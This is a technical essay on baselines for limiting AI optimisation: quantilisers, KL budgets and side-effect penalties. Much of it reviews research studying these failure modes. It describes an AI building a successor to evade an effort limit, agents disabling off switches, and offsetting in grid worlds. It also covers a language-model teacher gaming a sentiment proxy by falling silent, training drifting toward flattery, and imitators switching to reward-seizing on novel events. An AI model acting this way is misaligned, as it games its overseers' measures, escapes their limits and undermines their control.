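*Risks from Learned Optimization* measures amounts of optimisation in bits, counted as the number of times an optimiser can halve the space it is searching. The paper uses this measure to explain why training might produce a model that does its own searching. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and the world contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. If training gives the model a ready-made policy for each kind, each policy gets 1,000/*N* bits. Training could instead use 400 bits to give the model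 a search procedure, which adds 50 bits in any situation, and divide the remaining 600 among the policies. With 10 kinds of situation, ready-made policies get 100 bits each, while the searching model gets 600/10 + 50 = 110 for each. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 56. Training therefore favours models that search more strongly as the world becomes more varied.

The argument works only if we can tell when an optimiser has ruled out half of the possible policies. But as with the hospital's plans, the policies that make up half of one list may make up a tenth of another.

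We could count how many candidates a system examines, which gives a definite number without a baseline. In best-of-*n* sampling, this number also limits how much more likely any response can become, but only relative to the model that writes the responses. For example, picking the best of 1,024 letters is much less safe if a fraudster wrote them all than if an honest person did.

### Limits on computing, time and energy

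We can measure effort in physical units as well as by counting candidates. An engineer could tell an AI to paint the car using at most one hour, one kilowatt-hour of electricity and 10^15 computer operations. We can rank systems by these quantities and check them with a meter. The readings don't depend on what would have happened without the AI or on how we describe its actions. Such limits are the best counterexample to the claim that a cap needs a baseline.

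The engineer must still decide what the measurement covers, including whether to count the computing used in training and which machines belong to the system. None of these decisions requires a probability distribution.

A limit in kilowatt-hours can be set without knowing how much energy people normally use. Defenders of the claim might reply that a kilowatt-hour is a lot or a little only compared with normal use, but that comparison is needed to call the use "extreme", not to set the limit. Similarly, a council can set a speed limit from braking distances without knowing how fast people usually drive, though it would need the distribution of speeds to call a driver unusually fast.

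A better reply is that effort is different from optimisation. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who proposed measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky answered that these are resources the system uses. He would measure intelligence by dividing the optimisation power a system achieves by the resources it uses.

The same amount of optimisation can take very different amounts of effort. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each either up or down, and only one setting opens it. If nothing happens until every switch is right, a machine that tries the settings one by one needs about half a million attempts on average. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, the machine needs at most 20 flips. If every setting is equally likely under the baseline, opening the lock counts as 20 bits of optimisation in both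 cases, but the first machine does about 26,000 times as much work.

An effort limit can even favour the extreme plan. The hospital's AI could delete the waiting list in a second with almost no electricity, while hiring a doctor might take months. A tight limit would rule out hiring the doctor but still allow the AI to delete the list. It would also give the AI less time to check its plans for side effects.

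An effort limit also doesn't distinguish well between maximising and milder ways of choosing. GreaterWrong's entry on mild optimisation observes that a designer can often make a system take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random high-ranked one. Once the booking agent has ranked the eight flights, taking the first is no more work than picking at random from the top four.

### The lazy optimiser

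GreaterWrong's entry also describes how an AI could get round an effort limit. A clever enough person who wants to avoid hard work might build a powerful AI to do it for them. An AI that has to save effort could do the same, staying within its own limit while the system it built used any amount of computing.

The obvious remedy is to count whatever the AI sets in motion. GreaterWrong's entry proposes this for optimisation power, so that building a system that optimises hard would count as optimising hard. Measuring effort this way, however, requires a baseline again. Suppose the AI sends an email, and an engineer who reads it starts a computing job that uses ten gigawatt-hours. If the limit covers all the energy that anyone uses as a result of the AI's actions, the AI can hardly send an email. If it covers only the extra energy, we have to know whether the engineer would have run the job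 anyway.

Engineers could instead isolate the AI by running it on a computer with a fixed battery and no network connection, and letting people read only its final answer. This limit needs no baseline, but the answer might be a design for a stronger AI, which somebody might then build.

An effort limit may also help stop the AI from getting around it. If thinking counts towards the limit, the AI may settle on painting the car before it thinks of building a successor. Even a crude measure of effort could help here. But this works only if building a successor takes a lot of thought, and an AI that can start another agent with one command hardly needs to think about it.

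The lazy optimiser shows that an effort limit isn't enough to keep an AI safe. It doesn't show that the limit measures effort badly, since the first AI did very little work. An effort limit is still useful against systems that would otherwise search by brute force, but it doesn't limit how much an AI changes the world.

### What remains of the claim

Extreme optimisation does not always depend on a baseline if the term can mean using enormous amounts of computing, or reaching a target whatever people do to prevent it.

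The claim does hold for selectivity, meaning how narrow a range of possibilities a system steers towards. To say that a result is among the best thousandth, we have to give each alternative a weight and work out what share of the total weight belongs to alternatives at least as good as the result. If the weights add up to 1, they are a probability distribution, so any measure of selectivity needs a baseline distribution. This baseline may be a forecast of what would have happened without the system, but it could equally come from counting every option once, or from the process that generates a search's candidates.

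## Baselines meant to be neutral

Any measure of selectivity needs a baseline, but designers could perhaps choose one without deciding what is good. They could treat every action as equally likely, favour actions that a short computer program can produce, or ask what would happen if the system did nothing.

### Random actions

Suppose an AI types on a keyboard with 27 keys, for the letters and the space, and the baseline presses keys at random. Each keypress is worth about 4.75 bits, so any particular string of 50 characters has a probability of about 1/2^238. The AI can type any correct sentence, so its score depends on how many correct English sentences have that length. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, which suggests about 2^50 typical sentences. Many correct sentences aren't typical, so a more generous guess is two bits per letter,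 or 2^100 sentences. The chance of typing one of them at random is then 2^100/2^238, so a correct sentence scores 138 bits, compared with 188 using Shannon's figure. With the two-bit guess, a cap of 20 bits would stop the AI after about seven letters.

Physical skills look just as extreme. A humanoid robot that sends random signals to its motors will almost always twitch on the floor. Suppose it has 20 joints, and ten times a second each joint can bend, straighten or stay still. A minute of movement involves 12,000 choices. Even if only one in a hundred matters for making a cup of coffee, making it scores about 190 bits.

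An engineer could build a quantiliser with *q* = 1/2^190, which would let the robot make coffee. Its expected hidden cost could then be up to 2^190 times the baseline's. This may be acceptable, because random twitching does very little harm. If a random robot has a 1 in 2^200 chance of burning the house down, the quantiliser's chance is at most 1 in 2^10, or about one in a thousand. But if the true chance is 1 in 2^190, an exponent only 5% smaller, the guarantee rules out nothing. No experiment could measure the true chance, since a random robot would never make coffee or start a fire in any number of trials that people could run. Harm may also take less precision than useful work. If starting a fire takes 60 correct choices and making coffee takes 120, the random robot is 2^95 times as likely to start the fire.

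A KL budget works no better with this baseline. If the baseline makes *N* actions equally likely, a policy's divergence from it is log₂ *N* minus the policy's entropy, so the budget limits only how predictable the AI is. With the hospital's original list of four plans, a policy of always texting reminders has a divergence of 2 bits, and so does a policy of always deleting the waiting list.

### Short programs

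The uniform baseline also changes when somebody splits or merges options on the list. A baseline over computer programs, an idea Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, seems to avoid the need for a list. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the Solomonoff prior gives a string the probability that a computer running a program written by tossing a coin for each bit would produce output beginning with that string. A particular 100-bit program comes up with probability 1/2^100, so any string it prints is at least that likely. No algorithm can calculate the prior exactly, because that would require knowing what every program eventually does. Engineers would have to approximate it.

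The prior depends on which computer, known as the reference machine, runs the random programs. A string may need a short program on one machine and a long one on another, but the difference is limited. Suppose an interpreter of *c* bits lets machine A run programs written for machine B. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for B turns it into a program for A. For every string, however long, the shortest program on A is therefore at most *c* bits longer than the shortest on B, and the string is at least 1/2^*c* times as likely on A as on B.

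For prediction, a fixed constant usually stops mattering once there is enough data, but a cap on optimisation has no such data to outweigh it. An interpreter between two very compact languages may still take a few hundred bits, and a 1,000-byte interpreter takes 8,000 bits. The same plan could therefore score 10 bits on one machine and several hundred on another, so a cap of 20 bits means little until somebody chooses the machine.

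Designers could build a particular plan into the machine. Suppose any program that starts with a 1 deletes the hospital's waiting list, while a program that starts with a 0 runs the rest of its bits as usual. This machine can still do everything the ordinary one can, with programs one bit longer. But deleting the list now has a baseline probability of at least ½, so it scores at most 1 bit. We could rule out such a machine by requiring a simple one, but simplicity here means having a short description, and the length of a description depends on the language used.

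Even on a sensible machine, the prior can give extreme plans a higher probability than modest ones. "Paint every car pink" may have a shorter description than "paint this car pink", because the second plan has to specify which car. There are more than a billion cars, so specifying one can take about 30 bits. If the plans are otherwise equally complicated, the prior makes painting every car about a billion times as likely as painting the one the owner had in mind. Working out the necessary movements also takes a great deal of information about the world, but both plans need that.

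Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning. A policy that gets nearly the maximum reward has a short description, since it needs little more than code for searching through policies and a statement of the goal, which can be as short as "add up the rewards". If the whole program takes 5,000 bits, the Solomonoff prior makes every sequence of actions at least 1/2^5000 times as likely as the policy does, so the policy's KL divergence from the prior is at most 5,000 bits, however long the policy runs. If the baseline is random keypresses instead, the divergence of a policy that types a fixed text grows with every letter. A limit of 5,000 bits would then allow about 1,050 characters of ordinary typing, whereas with the Solomonoff prior it could allow a lifetime of pursuing reward as hard as possible.

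### Quantilisers and short outputs

A critic of quantilisers has argued that they are no safer than a perfect optimiser with a limited output, meaning an AI that can think about every possible plan but must state its choice in at most *n* bits. The critic claims that this AI and a quantiliser with *q* = 1/2^*n* do about equally well on any goal, give or take a constant number of bits. The argument assumes a rich encoding, in which the AI can state its choice as a short program that works out the plan in detail.

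The quantiliser can do at least as well as the best plan that *n* bits can specify. With a rich encoding, a random choice produces this plan with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*+*c*), where *c* is a constant. If *q* equals 1/2^(*n*+*c*), the plans at least as good as this one fill the quantiliser's whole top fraction, so it never picks a worse one.

A short program can generate a long list of plans that looks like a random sample from the baseline. If *n* is 20, about one plan in a million on the list belongs to the top 1/2^20 of the baseline, and the chance that the first ten million plans include none of these is less than 1 in 10,000. The limited optimiser can therefore specify such a plan using at most 24 bits for its position on the list, plus a fixed number of bits for the program. This plan is like one of the quantiliser's random picks. Since the optimiser chooses the best plan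 it can specify, it should do at least as well as the quantiliser.

The critic concludes that quantilisers have failed, because AI safety researchers had already considered restricting what an AI can output and weren't satisfied with it. An optimiser with restricted output and a quantiliser have similar guarantees. The optimiser always takes one plan, but that plan has a baseline probability of at least 1/2^(*n*+*c*). The optimiser therefore makes the plan at most 2^(*n*+*c*) times as likely as it is under the baseline, just as a quantiliser with *q* = 1/2^(*n*+*c*) would.

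The first half of the argument needs a baseline that gives every plan with a short description some minimum probability, whatever the plan does. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition. Random movements may also meet it if there is a computer nearby, because a robot could type a short program that carries out the plan and then switch itself off, so its later random movements wouldn't matter. Human behaviour may not meet it, because people almost never carry out some plans that are short to describe, such as poisoning a reservoir.

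The second half of the argument works only if a short program can sample from the baseline. A short program can generate random keypresses, but one that imitates people would be very long, and its length counts towards the constant. The argument is therefore much stronger against the uniform baseline and the Solomonoff prior than against quantilisers in general.

The size of the constant matters too. If *c* is 200, the argument shows only that a quantiliser with *q* = 1/2^220 matches an optimiser with 20 bits of output, which is no reason to worry about a quantiliser with *q* = 1/1000. But on the uniform baseline, useful work requires a far smaller *q*. At an estimated two bits per letter, a correct paragraph of 500 characters scores about 1,380 bits. A quantiliser with *q* = 1/2^1380 does at least as well as a perfect optimiser with 1,180 bits of output. That is enough for nearly 150 characters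 of computer code, and a command that erases a disk can be shorter than ten characters.

### What counts as doing nothing

Another possible baseline is a world in which the AI takes a null action, meaning whatever counts as doing nothing. GreaterWrong's entry on mild optimisation describes a quantiliser as an AI that predicts what would happen after the null action, then aims for somewhere in the top 1%, say, of those possible outcomes.

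This baseline gives ordinary events ordinary probabilities, but it also keeps good outcomes unlikely if they are very unlikely by default. Suppose a disease has a one in a billion chance of disappearing this decade without the AI's help. A quantiliser with *q* = 1/1000 can raise that chance to at most one in a million. The limit applies even to an outcome this good, because the designers don't know which unlikely outcomes carry hidden harms. If the default is a disaster, such as an epidemic that will almost certainly spread, the limit makes the disaster hard to prevent.

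Designers also have to define the null action. For a robot that hasn't started work, leaving it switched off seems reasonable. But an AI driving round a bend would crash if it did nothing, as Naiff and Goel (2023) note in their review *Low-impact agency*. If a car with no driver would crash 999 times in 1,000, an AI that stays on the road scores about 10 bits. With this baseline, the AI could also cause smaller harms without being penalised. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of spilling coffee in the car, which wouldn't be penalised because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

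For a process already running, GreaterWrong's entry *low impact* describes abortable plans, which people can cancel halfway with as little lasting effect as possible. An AI that paints cars with tiny self-copying machines would give each machine a self-destruct button. Doing nothing could then mean pressing the button rather than leaving the machines to multiply. But somebody has to design the cancellation, and for the car on the bend it might mean braking, pulling over or handing the wheel to a passenger.

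Two AIs can also hide each other's effects. *low impact* credits Armstrong with noticing this. Suppose two AIs share a task, and each would finish it alone if the other stopped. Without either of them, the task has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so together they score about 10 bits. But if either did nothing, the other would succeed 99% of the time, so each scores less than 0.02 bits when measured separately. An AI could lower its own score this way by building a backup of itself in advance.

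### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing side effects have tested several versions of the status quo. They typically give the agent

(reward for the task) − β × (distance from the baseline state),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline here is usually a single state of the world instead of a probability distribution, but designers still have to decide what would otherwise have happened. Krakovna and colleagues compared three choices in 2018:

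- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, with 20 runs of each design. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can reach equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone. With the starting state as the baseline and a penalty for lost options, it took the sushi off the belt, because a customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change. They call this interference. With either of the other two baselines, the agent didn't interfere, since the customer would have eaten the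 sushi anyway.

In another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty made the agent take the vase off, collect its points and then put the vase back. This is called offsetting: the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so putting it back brought the world closer to the baseline. *Low impact* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

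The stepwise baseline avoided offsetting in all eight versions, because the penalty applies to each change only once, when the agent makes it. Some penalties with the ordinary inaction baseline also led agents to disable their off switch, but none with the starting-state baseline did. The 2018 paper favoured stepwise inaction overall, though it reports no separate results for that baseline in the off-switch task.

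Stepwise inaction can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks immediately, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The researchers therefore simulated what would happen with and without the agent's latest action, assuming the agent did nothing afterwards. This detects the breakage in advance, but it doesn't always give the agent a reason to prevent it.

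Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate a problem with the stepwise inaction baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary inaction.

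| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's food | Saves the vase | Has a reason to close it |
| Inaction | Leaves the food alone | Often saves the vase, then puts it back | Has a reason to close it |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the food alone | Saves the vase | Has no reason to close it |

The first two columns describe what agents did in the experiments, and the last follows from the reasoning about the door.

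Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did, but only the first is desirable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, attribute the difference to the purpose of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shops, whereas it took the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking. To encourage one kind of undoing and prevent the other, a designer has to specify which consequences people wanted.

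The reward could prevent offsetting by continuing for as long as the vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm, that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the inaction baseline restarts regularly and covers only a limited period. A robot fetching groceries would then close the door behind it, but it wouldn't try to reverse a change from years ago that people had since based their plans on.

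Chaotic systems such as the weather are a problem for both inaction baselines. Moving an arm may change which storms form a year later, so almost any action takes the world far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues expect a strong penalty to stop the agent from acting at all. A weaker one would let it act, but might not distinguish a harmful change from the ordinary effects of movement. *low impact* adds that an AI bound to disturb the weather anyway might as well steer a hurricane to a place of its choice.

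Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. This would replace the single baseline state with a baseline distribution. If a city has a 2% chance of a hurricane next year whether or not the robot moves its arm, moving it doesn't change the forecast. Steering a hurricane towards the city would raise the chance well above 2%. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea.

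Even with a good forecast of the default, distance from it doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste, with an idle plant as the baseline. This penalty favours releasing a little poison over releasing a lot of oxygen. A penalty on change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

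Researchers also disagree about what the baseline should represent. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should be whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. They acknowledged that the default is often hard to specify. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy. For the car on the bend, the default is a crash, while a safe policy would keep following the road. The 2018 paper had suggested following the road, but noted that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. An expert could write a safe policy for each task, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always possible.

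## Human behaviour and trained models as baselines

The most common proposal for a baseline is what a person would do. People make coffee, steer round bends and write correct sentences, so none of these counts as extreme under this baseline. Deleting a hospital's waiting list would count as extreme, because people rarely do it. Language models seem to provide a ready-made baseline of this kind, because developers first train them to predict text that people wrote.

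### Which people, and what they know

Suppose a company wants its booking agent to choose flights as a person would. A student paying her own fare, a sales director and a clerk who gets no credit for saving money would give three different baselines. The clerk may also book differently at nine in the morning than at midnight, or when a manager is watching.

The baseline person's knowledge can matter even more. Suppose an AI opens a door by entering the correct 12-digit code. The AI scores about 40 bits if the person would have to guess, because a guess has a one in a trillion chance of being right, but almost nothing if the person knows the code. Designers will presumably want the imagined person to know whatever the AI knows. But an AI may have read a million patients' records, and nobody has ever made a decision with that much information in mind, so there is no data on what a person would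 do. There is also no data on how people behave when they can run ten thousand copies of themselves.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers prompting a language model to write as a good person explaining how they intend to do a task. The model will probably describe something a good person would do, but it might write as someone who only thinks of themselves as good, because the prompt fits that person equally well. If one in a hundred such people would cheat, and cheating raises the proxy score, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could pick only the cheats.

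### When the forecast is too good

A very accurate forecast of human behaviour causes a different problem. Suppose a model has learned the clerk's habits so well that it gives a 99.9% chance to the third-cheapest flight and a combined 0.1% to the two cheaper ones. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 books the third-cheapest flight 99% of the time, so it barely differs from the clerk. With *q* = 0.001, it books only the two cheaper flights.

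If the clerk would in fact never book those flights, the 0.1% reflects only the model's uncertainty about the clerk, and all of the second quantiliser's behaviour comes from that uncertainty. A better model might cut the figure to one in a million. Booking the second-cheapest flight would then score 20 bits instead of 10, although neither the clerk nor the flights had changed. With a perfect forecast, anything the clerk would not do has zero probability, so a cap allows only imitation of the clerk.

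The spread returns if the baseline covers many clerks and the model has no information about which one is on duty. But this spread comes from withholding information, and someone has to choose what to withhold. Demski raised much the same objection to bits of optimisation, that we have to decide what information to forget before we can say what would happen without an optimiser.

One reply is that people could easily have acted differently. People often pass over a plan because it didn't occur to them, rather than because they considered and rejected it. We could predict what a person would do in many slightly different circumstances, for example if the options were ordered or worded differently, if the room were a little colder, or if the person had just thought of a random word. The baseline is then the distribution of these predicted choices, which can still vary across circumstances even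 if each prediction is certain.

Suppose a hospital manager's choice among the four plans for shortening the waiting list depends on the order in which they are presented. Across the 24 possible orders, the manager chooses reminders in 18, Saturday clinics in five, a new doctor in one and deletion in none. If the proxy ranks a new doctor above Saturday clinics and both above reminders, a quantiliser with *q* = ¼ chooses Saturday clinics with probability 5/6 and a new doctor with probability 1/6. It never deletes the list, whatever the value of *q*, because the manager never chooses deletion.

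This works because the order of a list is no reason to choose one plan over another. Temperature is sometimes a reason, so imagining a warmer room leads to bad advice if the person is deciding whether to take a jacket, though it does little harm if they are choosing a flight. Designers therefore have to know which features of a situation are reasons for a given choice.

They also have to decide how far to vary the accidents. Small changes may not change the choice, but large ones, such as three nights without sleep, introduce actions that people later regret. If the exhausted manager would delete the list in one of a thousand versions, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.001 might choose that version.

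### An imitator is not the person

In practice, the baseline would be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the model's behaviour doesn't guarantee staying close to human behaviour.

Training brings an imitator's policy close to a person's, and a KL budget keeps a reward-seeking agent's policy close to the imitator's. This does not guarantee that the agent's policy is close to the person's, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Ordinary distance does, so if a shop is within a mile of the station and the station is within a mile of your home, the shop is within two miles of your home.

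Suppose a bookkeeper never sends money to an unverified account, and an imitator does so with a probability of one in a thousand but otherwise matches the bookkeeper exactly. Training compares the two on what the bookkeeper does, and on that test the imitator is nearly perfect, with a divergence of only 0.0014 bits. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the bookkeeper, because the agent sometimes sends money to an unverified account. An agent that always sends the money has a divergence of just under 10 bits from the imitator, so a budget of 10 bits would allow it.

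More data would help here. After seeing a million similar requests without one such payment, a good imitator should put the probability of paying near one in a million, and always paying would then diverge from the imitator by about 20 bits. This remedy works only if the imitator has seen similar requests before.

### Why new situations are different

To study unfamiliar situations, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator. It starts with the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates on a record of what trusted people did. The designers need only trust that these people will avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear.

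A few extra lines can make any program that predicts the people well change its behaviour when some event first happens. The new program then searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it. Until the event happens, the old and new programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights from those set by the prior. If the extra lines take 100 bits, the new program has 1/2^100 times the weight of the old one.

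The same trick works on every program the imitator considers, so when the event happens, at least 1/2^100 of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict people will start maximising reward. An agent that does so diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits over the rest of its life. If it takes a million more actions, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits per action.

The extra lines may be few. They describe the search for reward (which takes little code), how close to the maximum to aim, and the event (which can be anything simple that has never happened before). An agent that makes the best use of its budget must get at least as much reward as this policy does. If every way of getting that much reward is dangerous, as it might be when the surest way is to seize control of the reward itself, the budget doesn't prevent the danger. The agent could even save its budget by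 imitating people until something new happens.

A longer record does little to raise the safe budget. Each event in the record rules out programs that would have started maximising reward when it happened, since people didn't. But simple new events keep coming. The proof counts actions, so it can use an event such as "action number one trillion", which is short to describe and cannot have happened before. As the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event still to come rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

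Replacing a KL budget with a limit on total variation distance can make things worse. Total variation distance is the amount of probability we have to move to turn one policy into another. With a limit of 1%, the best strategy for the proxy is to move 1% of the probability from other actions to the highest-scoring one, even if people would never take it. This happens even if the imitator is perfect. A KL budget at least keeps an action impossible if the baseline gives it zero probability.

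No real system can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem does not imply that a neural network would give reward-maximising behaviour a probability of 1/2^100. But training on prediction does little to rule out such behaviour in situations outside the training data. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote both sides of 256-token conversations between a teacher and a student, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the teacher's side. The proxy was a small program's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The baseline was Mixtral before this training.

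An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty no longer constrained the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning anything. The agent was therefore built so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 nats (about 14 bits) or 20 nats (about 29 bits). Three experiments used the larger budget and four used the smaller, but one of those four was discarded because the agent had learned too little.

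The teachers gradually fell silent. When the student also says nothing, the sentiment program rates the empty reply as neutral and scores it 0.5, higher than many real replies would get. Silence was improbable at first, so the teacher with 20 nats used much of its budget on the first few turns. After that, staying silent used very little, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation contains several empty turns. This teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more rewards. The teacher with 10 nats didn't have enough to keep the conversation silent throughout, but it used almost all its budget on silence.

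Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher was better | Less optimised teacher was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but it doesn't take a strong one to see that a teacher shouldn't ignore a student.

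The teachers may have moved further from real people than from Mixtral. A policy that always does something with a baseline probability of one in 22,000 has a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the divergence from people probably exceeded 10 nats even when the divergence from Mixtral did not. This is plausible, but nobody measured how often real teachers stay silent in this way. The experiment also leaves out the step of the theory in which a behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

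A further test supports measuring divergence over whole conversations. Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget the same halved the average divergence per token. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The teacher incurred the divergence once, when it started the silence, and a longer conversation left more room for the silence to continue.

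A commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggests applying the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation have to look normal. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between full texts, so a second limit of the same size would add nothing. A tighter limit on summaries might help. For example, designers could allow 20 nats for the full text but only two for a summary such as "the teacher ignores the student". This would still compare summaries of the agent's conversations with summaries of Mixtral's, so it wouldn't close the gap between Mixtral and people.

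### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy, based on a design from 2022. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the explanations that fit the data, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the explanations that are still reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

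Suppose two explanations of the bookkeeper remain, and they are equally likely. An unfamiliar invoice arrives:

| | Query it | Wait | Pay at once | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second explanation | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| Ordinary imitator | 45% | 30% | 25% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 20% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

If the first explanation is true, the bookkeeper never pays at once. An agent with a budget of 2 bits could always pay at once if the baseline were the ordinary imitator, but no finite budget would allow this if the baseline were the pessimistic imitator.

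The general guarantee follows from taking the lowest value. As long as the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person really does. Any policy is then at least as far from the imitator, in KL divergence, as it is from the person, so a policy kept within 10 bits of the imitator is also within 10 bits of the person. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

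This makes the imitator very cautious. To be 99% sure of always keeping the true explanation, the designers have to set the threshold for discarding explanations below 1% of the true one's starting weight. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe the person, that weight is 1/2^1000, so the imitator must keep even explanations that look extremely unlikely. The more explanations it keeps, the more their predictions differ and the more often it asks for help. In an extreme case, it gives every action zero probability and can't do anything on its own.

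Requests for help become rarer over time, but there can still be many of them. In the 2022 design, the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all steps. If the probability at step *t* were 1/√*t*, this condition would hold, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

Nobody can yet run the design because it requires comparing too many explanations. A handful of trained models could approximate the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might leave out the same possibility. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people, and they expect their approach to achieve decent superhuman performance rather than the best possible.

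*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a later design that puts the caution into the agent's beliefs about reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a very large negative reward is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has a lot to lose by trying anything new. Suppose the worst reward is −1,000 and the agent thinks an untried scheme has a one in a thousand chance of causing it. That chance alone lowers the scheme's expected reward by a full point, which is as much as the scheme could earn in a step. When the agent's predicted value drops, control passes to a safe mentor. The designers no longer need a distribution over everything the mentor might do, but they still have to choose the mentor.

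Designers can also use a baseline without keeping the agent near it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses tasks that have no good reference policy. People compare the behaviour of a mediocre reference policy with that of an agent trained on the proxy reward, and say which is better. Where their answers contradict the proxy, the method corrects it, mostly by lowering rewards that were too high. The baseline therefore only needs to be good enough for these comparisons to reveal errors in the proxy.

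### Baselines that move

In the methods described so far, the baseline stays fixed while the agent trains. If developers keep resetting the baseline to the latest version of the model, the KL penalty applies only to changes made since the last reset.

The assistant that reviews business plans shows how the changes add up. In its first round of training, each point of reward doubled a reply's weight, and frank, noncommittal and flattering replies earned 0, 1 and 2 points. Suppose the developer now resets the baseline and trains again with the same reward and penalty, three more times:

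| | Frank | Noncommittal | Flattering | Bits from previous stage | Bits from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 25% | 25% | | 0 |
| Stage 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stage 2 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Stage 3 | 3% | 11% | 86% | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| Stage 4 | 1% | 6% | 93% | 0.04 | 1.61 |

A limit of 0.3 bits per stage would never stop this training. Each stage looks milder than the one before, yet the assistant is approaching constant flattery, which is 2 bits from the original. Adding up the stages also understates the change, giving just over half a bit, about a third of the true distance, because the KL divergences of successive stages don't sum to the overall divergence.

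Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the general result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With reward *r* and penalty strength β, each stage ideally multiplies a response's weight by e^(*r*/β), so *k* stages multiply it by e^(*kr*/β). A single run with penalty strength β/*k* has the same ideal result, so four stages at full strength are ideally equivalent to one run at a quarter of the strength.

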